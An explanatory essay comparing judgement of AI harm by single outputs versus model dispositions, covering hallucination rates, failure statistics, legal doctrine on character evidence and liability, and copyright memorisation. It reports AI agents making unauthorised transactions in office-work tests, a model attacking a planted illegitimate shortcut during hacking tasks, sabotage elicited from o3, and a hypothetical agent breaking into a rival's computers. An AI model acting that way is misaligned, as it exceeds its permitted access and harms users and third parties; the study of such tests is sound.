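# Judging AI Harm by Single Outputs or by a Model's Dispositions

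## Outputs, dispositions and the evidence that links them

When an artificial intelligence system does harm, people can judge either a single output or the model's dispositions. An output is something the model produced on one occasion, such as an answer, an image, a decision or an action. A disposition is how likely the model is to behave in a given way in a given kind of situation, whether or not that situation ever arises. Copyright and defamation law start from outputs, because a claimant has to point to a copied picture or a false sentence. Product liability, discrimination law and much AI safety testing focus on the tendency behind many outputs. Some researchers reject both starting points because they think safety is a property of the whole system in use, not of the model.

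Judging a single output takes different evidence from judging a model's dispositions, and the two judgements can differ. One error can ruin someone's reputation even if the model almost never errs. A model with a harmful tendency can also run for months without hurting anyone, if nobody happens to ask a question that triggers it.

### One answer judged two ways

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT, "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" (Davies, 2025, *OpenAI faces European privacy complaint*). The chatbot falsely answered that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year sentence, but it correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb, which set out the case in *AI hallucinations* (2025), complained to Norway's data protection authority under the GDPR, the European data protection law, which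 requires personal data to be accurate.

A reader can see what is wrong with this answer without knowing anything about ChatGPT's other answers. It makes a false claim about a named, real man, and the true details around the claim make it easier to believe.

But noyb also wrote that ChatGPT had falsely accused other people of corruption, child abuse and murder, which is an argument about the model's tendency. A list of bad answers shows that such answers occur, but estimating how often they occur also requires counting the questions that ChatGPT answered well.

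OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has done a count of this sort with PersonQA, a set of questions about people that can be answered from public information. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports hallucination rates (how often a model stated made-up things as fact) of 33% for o3, 48% for o4-mini and 16% for the older o1. OpenAI has since retired that system, and The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI's hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2% with the newer GPT-6 Astra, though that figure is not specific to questions about people. The PersonQA rates cover false answers of every kind, so they don't show how often these models falsely called people criminals. For *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his own life, where he could check every claim himself. A rate for one named person is probably closer to what Holmen would want to know.

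### How an output arises

A language model handles text in small pieces called tokens. Given the conversation so far, it uses its weights, which are numbers set during training, to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token, and higher values increase the chance of drawing an unlikely one.

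Users rarely interact with this process directly. The company puts its own instructions ahead of the user's question, may connect the model to a search engine, and may run filters that block a question or a finished answer. The deployed system is the model together with its instructions, filters, tools and interface.

An output is one draw, while a disposition is the pattern of probabilities across situations, including ones nobody has tried. For a single question, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the elicitation probability as the chance that a randomly drawn answer shows a specified behaviour. This probability can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, even though each answer either shows the behaviour or doesn't. The direct way to estimate it is to ask the question many times and calculate the share of answers that show the behaviour.

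A single output is weak evidence about that share. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes an experiment in which models received the same prompts repeatedly. The estimated failure rate was near zero with only a few samples per prompt and settled at a higher value with more. Even at temperature zero, about 5.5% of answers failed. A pooled rate like this could come from a few prompts that nearly always fail or from many that fail occasionally, and the two cases need different fixes.

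### Capability, propensity and the deployed system

Evaluators distinguish capability, what a model can do when instructed to, from propensity, what it tends to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes this distinction, and *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that both are dispositions. *Evaluated Properties*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, gives the example of a model that can write malicious code on request but never does so unprompted. A test of its coding skill would not show how it behaves unprompted.

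A single bad output can be evidence of a model's capability or of its disposition, depending on how the tester got it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, instructed o3 to sabotage another model and found that it could. OpenAI states that the result concerns capability, because o3 was told to carry out the sabotage.

How often a model makes false claims about people depends on both what it knows and how readily it guesses. On PersonQA, o3 knew more than o1 but also guessed more. It got more answers right (59% against 47%) and more wrong, which OpenAI attributes to o3 making more claims overall. Models differ widely in how readily they guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions on a factual test, while o4-mini declined 1%.

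Test results depend just as much on whether the model or the deployed system is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which models did office work through a browser and other applications, with ambiguous instructions and many chances to do damage. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, an instruction about when to stop and ask the user for approval. Users get the version with the policy.

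| Share of tasks with a misaligned outcome | Without policy | With policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, all kinds | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, all kinds | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, unauthorised transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |

Without the policy, Sol's overall rate is more than five times Astra's. The right-hand column alone shows a rate less than three times Astra's. Most of Sol's good behaviour with other people's money came from the instruction.

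### From a rate to a number of harms, and back

Suppose a chatbot makes a harmful false accusation with probability p in each conversation, and people hold n conversations with it. The expected number of harms is

n × p

With p at one in a million and n at 100 million, that comes to 100 people in Holmen's position. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) takes this approach from reliability engineering, where engineers use the failure rate of one part to estimate how many failures to expect in service. People who read about 100 victims in the news can't tell whether the model fails often or is just widely used unless they know n.

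The chance of at least one harm in n independent conversations is

1 − (1 − p)^n

because each conversation passes without harm with probability 1 − p, and the chance that all of them pass is that number multiplied by itself n times. At one in a million, a million conversations give a 63% chance of at least one harm, and 100 million make it a practical certainty. A test of 3,000 conversations has only a 0.3% chance of turning one up. So a model that will produce about 100 false accusations in use passes that test 99.7% of the time.

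Testers need to go the other way, from clean results to a limit on p. If the true rate were p, the chance of n clean tests in a row would be (1 − p)^n. Set that equal to 5% and solve for p, and for small p the answer is very nearly

3 / n

If n tests produce no failures, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate p is below about 3/n, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure with a probability above 95%.

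| Clean tests | Upper limit on p | Harms still possible in 100 million conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 100 |

Three thousand tests without a harmful output are still consistent with as many as a hundred thousand harms in deployment, though the true number may be zero.

These calculations rest on assumptions that real testing often violates, including that the tries are independent. Suppose 3,000 tests consist of 30 questions asked 100 times each. If failure depends mostly on the question, this is closer to 30 independent tests than to 3,000, and the limit on p is about 10%, not 0.1%. Broadwater treats independence as a practical approximation and warns that shared conditions on the company's servers can correlate repeated answers, which makes the stated uncertainty too small. Correlation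 doesn't change the expected count n × p, because averages add up regardless, but it does change how the harms are spread over time. An average of 100 a year can mean about 100 every year, or 10,000 in one year out of a hundred after a bad update.

Tests also differ from real use, which can make estimates of p too high or too low. OpenAI builds many of its test sets from conversations that earlier models handled badly, and says the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, so those tests overstate p. Other tests cover too few situations. In one, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an illegitimate shortcut nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI says the zero does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere, since the test covered two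 planted services in one unusual kind of task. The 3/n limit applies only to situations like those in the test.

Even when test questions and real questions are of the same kind, p varies from question to question, and the average can hide which questions are dangerous. If one question in 10,000 draws a false accusation half the time and the rest never do, the average rate is one in 20,000, or 5,000 false accusations in 100 million conversations. About three quarters of 3,000-question test sets would contain none of the dangerous questions, and repeating the harmless ones would never produce a false accusation.

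Jones and colleagues have a partial answer for less extreme cases. They observed that many questions that look safe have small but nonzero elicitation probabilities, and that the largest probabilities grow predictably with the number of questions. They fit a line to the ten highest probabilities (on a transformed scale) and extend it to larger numbers of questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. That is accurate enough to be useful for a decision about release, but very rough for anything finer. They did not account for changes in the kind of question between testing and use, and they note that real attackers adapt.

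### Packed glass

*Extended Intelligence* (2022), a philosophical paper, uses fragility, the stock example of a disposition. A fragile glass breaks when struck, but it is fragile even while it stands untouched on the shelf. Philosophers add that a fragile glass packed in foam survives being dropped but is still fragile. The packing masks the disposition, which means it prevents the breaking without changing the glass. Toughening the glass would be a different kind of remedy because it would change the glass itself.

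A filter that checks finished answers and withholds accusations of crime stops users from seeing them, but it doesn't change the model's disposition, so the model produces them as often as before. Retraining the model comes closer to changing the disposition itself.

noyb met this difference in an earlier complaint, from April 2024, about a wrong date of birth for a public figure. By noyb's account OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could only block it on certain prompts, and noyb objected that the false information stays in the system. It makes a similar objection for Holmen. ChatGPT now searches the internet when someone asks who a person is, and it has stopped calling him a murderer, but noyb says the incorrect data may still be there underneath. Hamburg's data protection authority starts from the opposite end. According to IAPP's *Ghosts in the algorithm*, the authority separates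 the language model from the system around it, holds that the model contains no personal data, and looks to the outputs.

It is hard to settle what the weights "contain", but judging the danger may not require it. A tester can switch the search off, ask the model who Holmen is a few hundred times, and count how many answers repeat the murder story. If some do, the model still has the disposition, however the weights encode it.

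The packing analogy strictly fits only safeguards that act after the model produces an answer, such as a filter on answers. Search results and confirmation policies reach the model as text before it answers, so they change the situation it is responding to. A model that behaves well with the policy in its context and badly without it has one disposition that covers both situations.

The bare model's behavior matters to the extent that people can remove or bypass its safeguards. This happens when someone downloads the weights and runs the model alone, or words a request so that the filter misses it. This is a good reason to run safety tests without the outer safeguards, as OpenAI does for many of the tests in its Astra card. For a person who only uses the finished product, the model and its safeguards matter as a whole, and the whole may be safe even if the bare model is not.

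### Four purposes of a judgement

Whether to look at the output or the disposition depends a good deal on what the judgement is for.

Deciding whether to compensate a victim requires examining the specific output. Holmen's claim rests on what ChatGPT wrote about him, whether it was false, who might read it and how it affected him. Even a hallucination rate of one in a billion would not change whether that statement was false.

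Preventing a repetition requires more, and the remedy depends on what should not be repeated. noyb asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model to eliminate inaccurate results, and suggested a fine. Deleting a stored answer does not change what the model generates next. Blocking Holmen's name protects only Holmen, so protecting other people requires a change to the model or the system. OpenAI measured both kinds of repetition when it tested GPT-6 Astra. Using conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, it checked whether the new model repeated that particular error and, separately, whether it made any error at all. noyb still lists its complaint as pending, with Ireland's regulator leading the case since June 2025.

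The decision whether to release a model has to rest on its dispositions, because the harmful outputs don't exist yet. The people deciding have test results, a guess at n and some idea of how the public will use the product, so their decision is subject to every weakness of the 3/n limit.

Finding the cause of an output also requires knowing the model's tendencies. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* noted that it was unclear how the answer came about, which combined correct family details with an invented crime. OpenAI's general explanation for hallucination is that most scoreboards rank models on accuracy, so a model that guesses looks better than one that answers that it doesn't know. That would account for a habit of guessing, but not for why the guess about this man was murder.

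### What researchers measure

In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) surveyed how computing researchers assess whether AI systems live up to ethical principles such as fairness and privacy. They collected 791 measures from 257 papers and sorted them by the part of the system each one examines. Of these, 453 (57.3%) examined the model, 337 (42.6%) the output, and 201 the interaction between user and output. Some measures fell into more than one category.

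One of the measures, the HONEST score, is the proportion of a model's completions that contain offensive language. It examines outputs, but because it is a rate, it estimates a disposition. The 42.6% is therefore not the share of researchers who judge single outputs. The survey's database search also stopped at August 2023, before much of the current work on chatbots and agents.

Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component, such as the model or its output, to a harm that users later experienced. Only about 27% of the measures had an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the papers that gave one discussed what level would be acceptable.

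## Why courts judge people by their acts, and whether the reasons apply to models

Courts have long faced the same choice about people, and they generally try a person for an act rather than for their character. Two American rules show this in practice. One limits the evidence lawyers can use to prove an act, and the other limits what a state can make a crime.

Federal Rule of Evidence 404 bars lawyers from using a person's character or other crimes to show that he acted in keeping with that character on a particular occasion. If a man is on trial for stealing a car in May, the prosecutor can't argue that his thefts in January and March show he is the kind of man who steals cars. The prosecutor can bring up the earlier thefts for another purpose, such as showing that he knew how to get past a certain lock. Lawyers often use this exception, and according to *Character Assassination*, a law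 review article on amending the rule, courts admit evidence of other misdeeds in criminal trials every day. In 1994 Congress went further and adopted rules, set out in the Federal Evidence Review, that allow evidence of similar acts in sexual assault and child molestation cases.

The U.S. Supreme Court set the limit on crimes in *Robinson v. California* (1962). A California statute made it a crime to "be addicted to the use of narcotics", punishable by at least 90 days in jail. Police officers had seen needle marks on Robinson's arms, and the trial judge told the jurors they could convict him for being an addict even if they did not find that he had used drugs in Los Angeles. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It reasoned that addiction is an illness, and that even one day in prison would be cruel and unusual punishment for having a common cold. But the opinion left states free to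 act on addiction without punishing it, by forcing addicts into treatment and confining them for it.

### Where the law does judge tendencies

Rule 404 doesn't exclude evidence of a tendency when the case is about that tendency. The Advisory Committee on Proposed Rules, which drafted the federal rules, gives the example of a claim that someone negligently lent a car to an incompetent driver. The driver's incompetence is part of the claim, so the claimant has to prove it, and can do so with specific past incidents. Many complaints against AI companies, including claims of defective design, have the same form. They allege that the company released a model it should have known was unfit. In such a case, the model's other outputs are evidence of whether it was unfit.

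Courts also admit evidence of habit, under Rule 406. The Committee quotes McCormick, a standard work on evidence, to distinguish habit from character. Character is a general tendency, such as being careful in all situations. A habit is a regular response to a specific, repeated situation, such as always going down a particular stairway two stairs at a time. After a plane crash killed everyone on board, one court allowed evidence that a man had flown planes from the same factory on four other occasions, to show that he was the pilot and not a guest. Another court excluded evidence of a defendant's religious habits, which he offered to show that he was at home keeping the Sabbath at the time of a larceny. The court considered religious observance too much a matter of will to be treated as invariable. The Committee says that proving a habit depends on "adequacy of sampling and uniformity of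 response", but that nobody can set precise standards for either.

Detention for dangerousness goes much further, because the state acts on a prediction. In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to let Kansas confine a man with a long history of molesting children after his prison term. The majority held that this wasn't punishment, because Kansas used his past crimes only as evidence of danger and had to release him once he was no longer dangerous. Kansas had to prove a mental abnormality as well as the danger. In *Kansas v. Crane* (2002), the Court added that the state must prove serious difficulty in controlling behaviour. The justices feared that without this requirement, states could use civil confinement against ordinary repeat offenders, who belong in the criminal courts.

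Courts are least reluctant to judge by tendencies in cases about animals. Under the traditional rule, as the Illinois Courts set it out in their jury instructions, the owner of a domestic animal must pay for an injury, however careful he was, if the animal had an uncommon dangerous tendency and he knew about it. (Illinois has since widened owners' liability by statute.) Under California's instructions, which Justia publishes, the wrong is keeping the animal at all with that knowledge. A first bite is therefore both evidence of the tendency and notice to the owner. According to Dog Bite Law's *The “Dangerous Propensity”*, a lawyer's guide, a claimant can win without an earlier bite if the dog had shown in other ways that it wanted to bite people.

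### Choice, character and the single act

Theorists of criminal law disagree about why the act matters. *Character, Choice and Criminal Responsibility* (Mousourakis, 1998) describes the two main views. Character theorists hold that a conviction expresses a judgement on the offender, so it is fair only if the act reveals a flaw in the offender's character. They accept excuses when the act doesn't reveal such a flaw, as when someone is forced at gunpoint to commit a crime. Choice theorists, of whom H. L. A. Hart is the best known, hold that the state may punish only people who had the capacity and a fair opportunity to obey the law, and that it doesn't matter whether the choice was typical of them.

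Even character theorists don't want courts to examine a defendant's whole life. George Fletcher, a leading character theorist, accepts that inferring character from one deed is artificial. He would still limit the trial to that deed, to uphold legality and to protect the suspect's privacy from an open-ended inquiry into his moral worth.

Critics of character theory object that people with good characters sometimes do bad things. A man with a spotless record who steals an umbrella on impulse is still guilty of theft. Mousourakis, who sides with the theory, replies that every harmful action expresses an undesirable trait, whether or not it is typical of the person. This seems to leave little of the theory. If one theft is always enough to establish the trait, citing the trait adds nothing to citing the theft, and one theft is weak evidence of how the man will behave next week.

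Antony Duff argues in *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?* (2005) that to be responsible is to be answerable to somebody for something, which requires a capacity to recognise reasons and be guided by them. A person needs this capacity both when he acts and at his trial, where he has to understand the charge and respond to it. In Duff's view, the capacity determines who can answer at all, while choice and character are rival accounts of what people answer for.

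*Virtue's Domain* argues that punishment in practice already rests on a view of offenders as people of poor character, and that the results are terrible. In *Virtue, Vice and the Criminal Law*, a reply to the legal theorists Huigens and Yankah, Duff (2012) distinguishes the claim that the law should aim at some further good, such as virtue, from the claim that vice is the proper object of criminal liability. The two are easy to confuse, but someone can believe that good laws make better citizens and still want courts to convict only for acts.

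To decide whether someone could have resisted an impulse, Duff asks whether that person would have resisted it given a good enough reason. Nobody can replay the moment with a human defendant, but a tester can restore a model's conversation, add a stronger reason against the harmful answer, and see whether the answer changes.

Passing this test would show only that reasons in the prompt affect the output. Duff also requires the defendant to answer for what he did. A fresh copy of a chatbot may well apologise when shown the transcript, but it has no memory of the conversation and might apologise just as readily for an answer from another company's model. It is therefore unclear whom a court would be calling to account.

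### Trying the reasons on a model

Rule 404 covers evidence about a person, so by its terms it doesn't exclude evidence about a model. The reasons behind it might still apply. Both the Committee and the theorists offer reasons, though the Committee concedes that the pattern of rules and exceptions rests "more in history and experience than in logic". A model differs from a defendant in ways that are relevant to each reason. Engineers can copy a model, reset it to the state it was in just before a harmful output, and run it from there thousands of times.

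One reason courts judge people by their acts is that juries overrate character. The Committee quotes California's law reformers, who called character evidence "of slight probative value" and potentially very prejudicial. The complaint about probative value is much weaker for a model. Suppose a man says that a chatbot called him a thief, but he has only a typed copy and the company denies it. Experts restore the same version with the same settings and ask his question 1,000 times. If the accusation appears in 400 of the answers, his story is easy to believe. If it never appears, the 3/n rule puts its probability below about 0.3%. That counts against him but doesn't settle the matter, because rare answers do occur. Courts never get habit evidence this good about people. If the company kept a log, the output can be read there, and nobody needs to infer it from the model's tendencies.

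Prejudice is a different problem because it comes from the jurors. The California reformers feared that jurors would punish a man for his bad character, regardless of what he did on the day in question. Jurors who hear that a chatbot falsely called several other people murderers may want to make the company pay for harming those people too. They may also infer a high error rate from five shocking examples if nobody has told them how many answers were fine.

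**Behaviour varies with the situation.** This reason applies to models almost as well as it does to people. In OpenAI's office-work tests, an instruction about asking for approval prevented most of GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions. Calling Sol reckless or careful with other people's money without specifying the situation would repeat the mistake McCormick warned about with people. The thousand reruns are limited in the same way, because a rate measured in one exact situation may be poor evidence about a slightly different one.

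In English law, a keeper's liability under the Animals Act 1971 can be based on characteristics that a species normally shows only "at particular times or in particular circumstances", as an Oxford University Press textbook explains. For example, a dog may be dangerous only while guarding her puppies. A finding about a model could likewise name both the behaviour and the circumstances in which it occurs.

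Copying does make it safer to generalize about a fault from one copy of a model to the rest. In *Rhodes v. MacHugh*, a Washington case, a man injured by a ram asked for strict liability, arguing that rams in general are dangerous. The court refused and kept the rule that the owner must have known that the particular animal was abnormally dangerous. Rams can differ in temperament, so there is good reason to ask about the individual. But copies of a model with the same weights and settings have the same dispositions, so a fault found in one is a fault in all of them, even though they are used in different circumstances.

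**People must be free to choose otherwise.** Convicting someone on his record denies him the chance to behave better than he has before. Hart's requirement of a fair opportunity to obey protects that chance. A model's harmful output could also have been different, but only because the software might have drawn a different token, and it's hard to see how it is unfair to a model when testers predict its next answer from its last thousand. This depends on what models are like now, and the objection to judging by record would apply to a system that could answer for itself in Duff's sense. Hart's principle does protect the company, which makes choices and should have had a fair chance to find and fix the fault.

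**Liberty is at stake.** Kansas had to prove an abnormality and a lack of control as well as danger because it wanted to confine a man, perhaps for life. Withdrawing or retraining a model confines no one, so danger alone can be enough to justify it, and a company can act on a bad test result before anyone is hurt. Withdrawal does take a tool away from users and costs the company money. These losses are far less serious than confinement, but a regulator should still have sound evidence before ordering a withdrawal.

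One of Fletcher's two reasons is privacy. A model has no private life to protect, although the people whose conversations are in its logs do. The other is legality, the principle that people should be able to know in advance what the law forbids. It matters just as much for models, because a company needs to know before release what failure rate would be unlawful.

### Who answers for the model

If a model can't be held responsible for what it does, someone else must be. Many legal rules depend on what the wrongdoer intended or knew, but current AI systems don't have intentions in the way that people do. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that people who act through these systems might therefore escape liability. They propose objective standards, which measure conduct against what a reasonable person would do. Where a rule requires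 intention, they think the law should presume that the program intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions.

The duty then falls on three groups of people and companies. Those who use an AI system are responsible for what it does on their behalf, as an employer is for an employee. If it signs a contract for them, they can't object that they didn't know what it was doing. Those who design, train or supervise the system are responsible if they do so carelessly. Those who host it for others must make it reasonably safe for ordinary use. Replacing a human with a machine should not lower the standard of care, so a company that uses AI to do a trustee's work owes its clients the same care a trustee would.

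This resembles the traditional rule about dogs, except that the dog rule depends on what the owner actually knew. Applied to AI, that rule would reward a company for not testing, because the company would not learn of the model's tendency. Under a standard of reasonable care, the company would be at fault for not testing.

Ayres and Balkin also explain why liability sometimes depends on what a human speaker knew. People who fear liability for honest mistakes may keep quiet, which harms free speech. A program feels no such fear, so they see no reason to extend this protection to it. But a company that fears liability may block its model's true answers along with the false ones. The negligence standard they favour for false statements reduces this risk, because a company that took reasonable care would not be liable. Some risk remains because a company can't be sure in advance what a court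 will find reasonable.

The most serious objection is that the premise that AI systems lack intentions is going out of date. Ayres and Balkin themselves limited this claim to the systems of the time. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, cite experiments in which autonomous AI agents kept pursuing goals and developed strategies. Suppose such an agent, told to win a contract, decides to break into a rival's computers, which nobody asked for or could reasonably have foreseen. Calling the break-in a "risk" leaves out the plan, which is what was wrong with it. Worse, if the user and the maker both took reasonable care, the victim gets no compensation.

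Much of the reply comes from the rule about dogs. A dog that attacks a postman also has a goal, and may pursue it cleverly, but the law could make the keeper pay without putting the dog on trial. Ayres and Balkin allow for strict liability, or liability without fault, where the law would impose it on a human doing the same thing. Lawmakers could extend it to especially dangerous uses of agents, so that victims would recover damages even if everyone had been careful. Gervais and Nay also don't want to make AI systems legal persons. They propose factors for deciding when to treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and they keep that decision separate from the agent's legal status. Their approach is close to the presumed intention that Ayres and Balkin already accept. Evidence of planning would also change what a careful designer has to do. In *Law-Following AI*,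 O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue for designing agents to obey the law, which would make a disposition to refuse the break-in part of the design.

The reply works only if a court can find the keeper. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan points out that corporations, Hindu idols and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders, whom the law can locate, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent sometimes has no identifiable human in that position. She concludes that the problem is enforcement, and that legal personhood would not solve it. Suing the agent would help very little, since it has no money unless someone gives it some. But if a stranger downloads a model's weights, runs an agent anonymously and disappears, placing a duty of reasonable care on the stranger doesn't help the victim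 either. The only people a court can still reach may be those who released the weights, and the case against them would depend on what they could have known about the model's dispositions when they released them.

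## Copyright: is the infringement in the answer or in the model?

In copyright cases, courts usually compare a protected work with something that resembles it. The court asks whether the defendant copied the work, because two people can write similar lines independently, and whether the copy took enough of what copyright protects. Copyright covers the way a work expresses its content, but anyone may use its facts and ideas. A chatbot that prints a page of a novel word for word is therefore much more likely to infringe than one that outlines the plot in new words.

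Judges in Munich made this comparison in July 2026 for tunes from Suno, an American service that turns short text prompts into songs. GEMA, a German society that manages composers' and songwriters' rights, had sued Suno over six compositions. According to Conventus Law, the judges took the position of an average listener, refused to appoint an expert, and compared the originals with Suno's versions note by note. They found the melody and dramatic build of "Atemlos durch die Nacht" in Suno's version. The comparison did not depend on how often Suno's software produces the tune.

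American judges have also resisted infringement claims that don't compare particular outputs with the plaintiffs' works. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) cites a California ruling that dismissed the claim that every output of a model infringes the books in its training data. Judges in New York let other claims against OpenAI proceed, in which the plaintiffs alleged that particular outputs were substantially similar to their works.

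A company can answer a complaint about one output by blocking that output. Blocking isn't enough if the model itself is a copy, because every server that holds the weights holds an infringing copy, even if nobody ever asks for the work. Lemley and Cooper write that courts paid little attention to this possibility until November 2025, when a German court ruled that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics and an English court ruled that an image generator was not a copy of the pictures used to train it.

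### From lyrics on the screen to lyrics in the weights

Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* (2025) reports that the German case *GEMA v OpenAI* concerned the lyrics of nine songs, including Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken" and Rolf Zuckowski's "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei". OpenAI had used the lyrics to train GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and ChatGPT displayed them when GEMA asked. According to Osborne Clarke's summary, OpenAI argued that its models store only statistical knowledge and that users' prompts caused any infringement.

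The Munich Regional Court, which ruled for GEMA on 11 November 2025, began with the factual question of whether the models had memorised the lyrics. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the court took memorisation to mean that the parameters "completely adopt the training data" instead of only extracting information from it. The judges could not read the lyrics off the weights, so they inferred memorisation from three facts set out in Verfassungsblog's *If It Looks Like a Duck* (2025): the lyrics were in the training data, the models reproduced them in recognisable form, and very simple prompts were enough to get them.

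The simple prompts are important because a prompt can itself contain the song. If a user pastes in a verse and asks ChatGPT to repeat it, the result proves nothing about the weights. OpenAI showed the court how somebody could piece lyrics together word by word with a long series of prompts. But a user who only asks for the words of a song supplies almost none of them, so they have to come from somewhere else. (With web search on, they could come from a website, which is why a test for memorisation has to rule that out.)

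German copyright law counts any physical fixation of a work as a reproduction if it can make the work perceptible, even indirectly. A record, for example, holds a copy of a song because a player can make it audible. CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* explains that the court treated prompting as a similar intermediate step, and thought it irrelevant that the lyrics exist in the model only as probability values spread across many parameters. The court also found separate infringements in ChatGPT's answers, where the songs were still recognisable despite some invented words in the lyrics.

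The judges held OpenAI, not the user, responsible for those answers. OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed the model and decided to offer it despite the risk. It had also known of the problem since GEMA notified it, and could have trained a new model or bought a licence in the meantime.

OpenAI also relied on an exception in EU law for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them automatically. The court accepted that this can cover the preparation of training data, but not lyrics that end up in the finished model, because keeping a whole song goes beyond analysing it. According to Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), the judgment confirms that the exception covers training, provided that the training doesn't lead to memorisation. This rule is awkward for developers, who can't be sure whether a training run was lawful until somebody has tested the finished model.

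The court ordered OpenAI to stop showing the lyrics and to stop reproducing them in the models. OpenAI could probably comply with the first order by adding a filter for nine songs. The second is much harder. OpenAI told the court that "there is no unlearning", but MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* gives a more optimistic account. It describes a training method that randomly leaves out some tokens during text prediction, so that the model never learns a whole passage, and "unlearning" methods meant to weaken particular content after training. If methods like these work reliably on large commercial models, a court could expect a company to remove a song without retraining the model from scratch. The judgment was open to appeal when CMS wrote about it.

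### How likely is a model to recite a passage?

The Munich judges treated memorisation as something a model has either done or not done for a given song. Researchers can measure it on a scale. The probability that a model will produce a particular passage is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens, each calculated with the preceding tokens in place:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so over 50 tokens (roughly 35 to 40 English words), small differences in each token's probability make an enormous difference to the result.

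| Probability of each token | Probability of all 50 | Average tries needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 60% | 1.7 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 13 |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 194 |
| 0.50 | about 1 in 10¹⁵ | about 10¹⁵ |

The last row shows why a long verbatim match is such good evidence. A model that has learned English well but never seen the passage will give many of the passage's words probabilities well below one half, so it would almost never produce all 50 words by luck. But any competent model can continue a list of the months, so a careful tester would check whether a similar model trained without the work also assigns the passage a high probability.

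A tester with access to the token probabilities can calculate a model's chance of producing a passage without having it generate anything. The tester feeds the passage to the model and multiplies the probabilities of its tokens. This method can measure chances of one in a billion, which are too small to find by prompting repeatedly. It also avoids the limit on clean tests, at least for one known passage after one known prompt.

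With the same weights, the passage can be rare or certain depending on the temperature, a setting that the company controls. In the row where every token has a probability of 0.9, the passage appears about once in 194 tries if the software draws tokens at random according to those probabilities. At temperature zero it appears every time, because the software always picks the most likely token, and a token with probability 0.9 must be the most likely one.

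The chance of an exact copy also falls with length. If each token has a 0.99 probability of matching the original, a 500-token passage has only a 0.7% chance of being reproduced exactly, so a model that usually recites a paragraph may rarely reproduce a page without errors. A reader would still recognise a page with a few errors, though, so the probability of an exact match understates the chance of a recognisable copy.

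In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues measured how much of various books had been memorised by models whose weights anyone can download. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book, calculated the probability that it would continue with the next 50, and repeated this throughout the book. The largest models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42% of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to produce the next 50 tokens more than half the time. To do that, a model has to give each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of nearly 0.99 on average.

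These results make it hard to defend a general claim that language models do or don't contain their training data. It depends on the model, the book, and even the passage.

### Does a model contain what it can recite?

A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann argue in *The Files are in the Computer* (2025) that if a model can produce a memorised work, the work must be encoded in its parameters. *The rare bug is an existential threat* quotes them as saying, "There is nowhere else it could be." A short prompt doesn't contain the chapter that follows, and neither does the software that draws the tokens.

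This seems right about information, but whether it makes the weights a "copy" in law is a separate question. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* objects that the evidence before the Munich court concerned outputs, and that the court assumed the rest about what the weights are. Training does make ordinary copies when a company collects and prepares the texts, but the company can delete them all afterwards. What remains is a very long list of numbers, in which nobody can find a song at a particular place.

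The fact that a work has no particular location in a model is a weak reason to deny that the model contains a copy. A compressed or encrypted file doesn't contain legible words either, and a court would readily find a copy in it. A better objection is that the user may have to supply much of the work to get it out. A patient user could guide almost any language model through a song one word at a time, but most of the song would then come from the user. So a model's ability to produce a work is evidence that it contains a copy only when we know what the prompt supplied.

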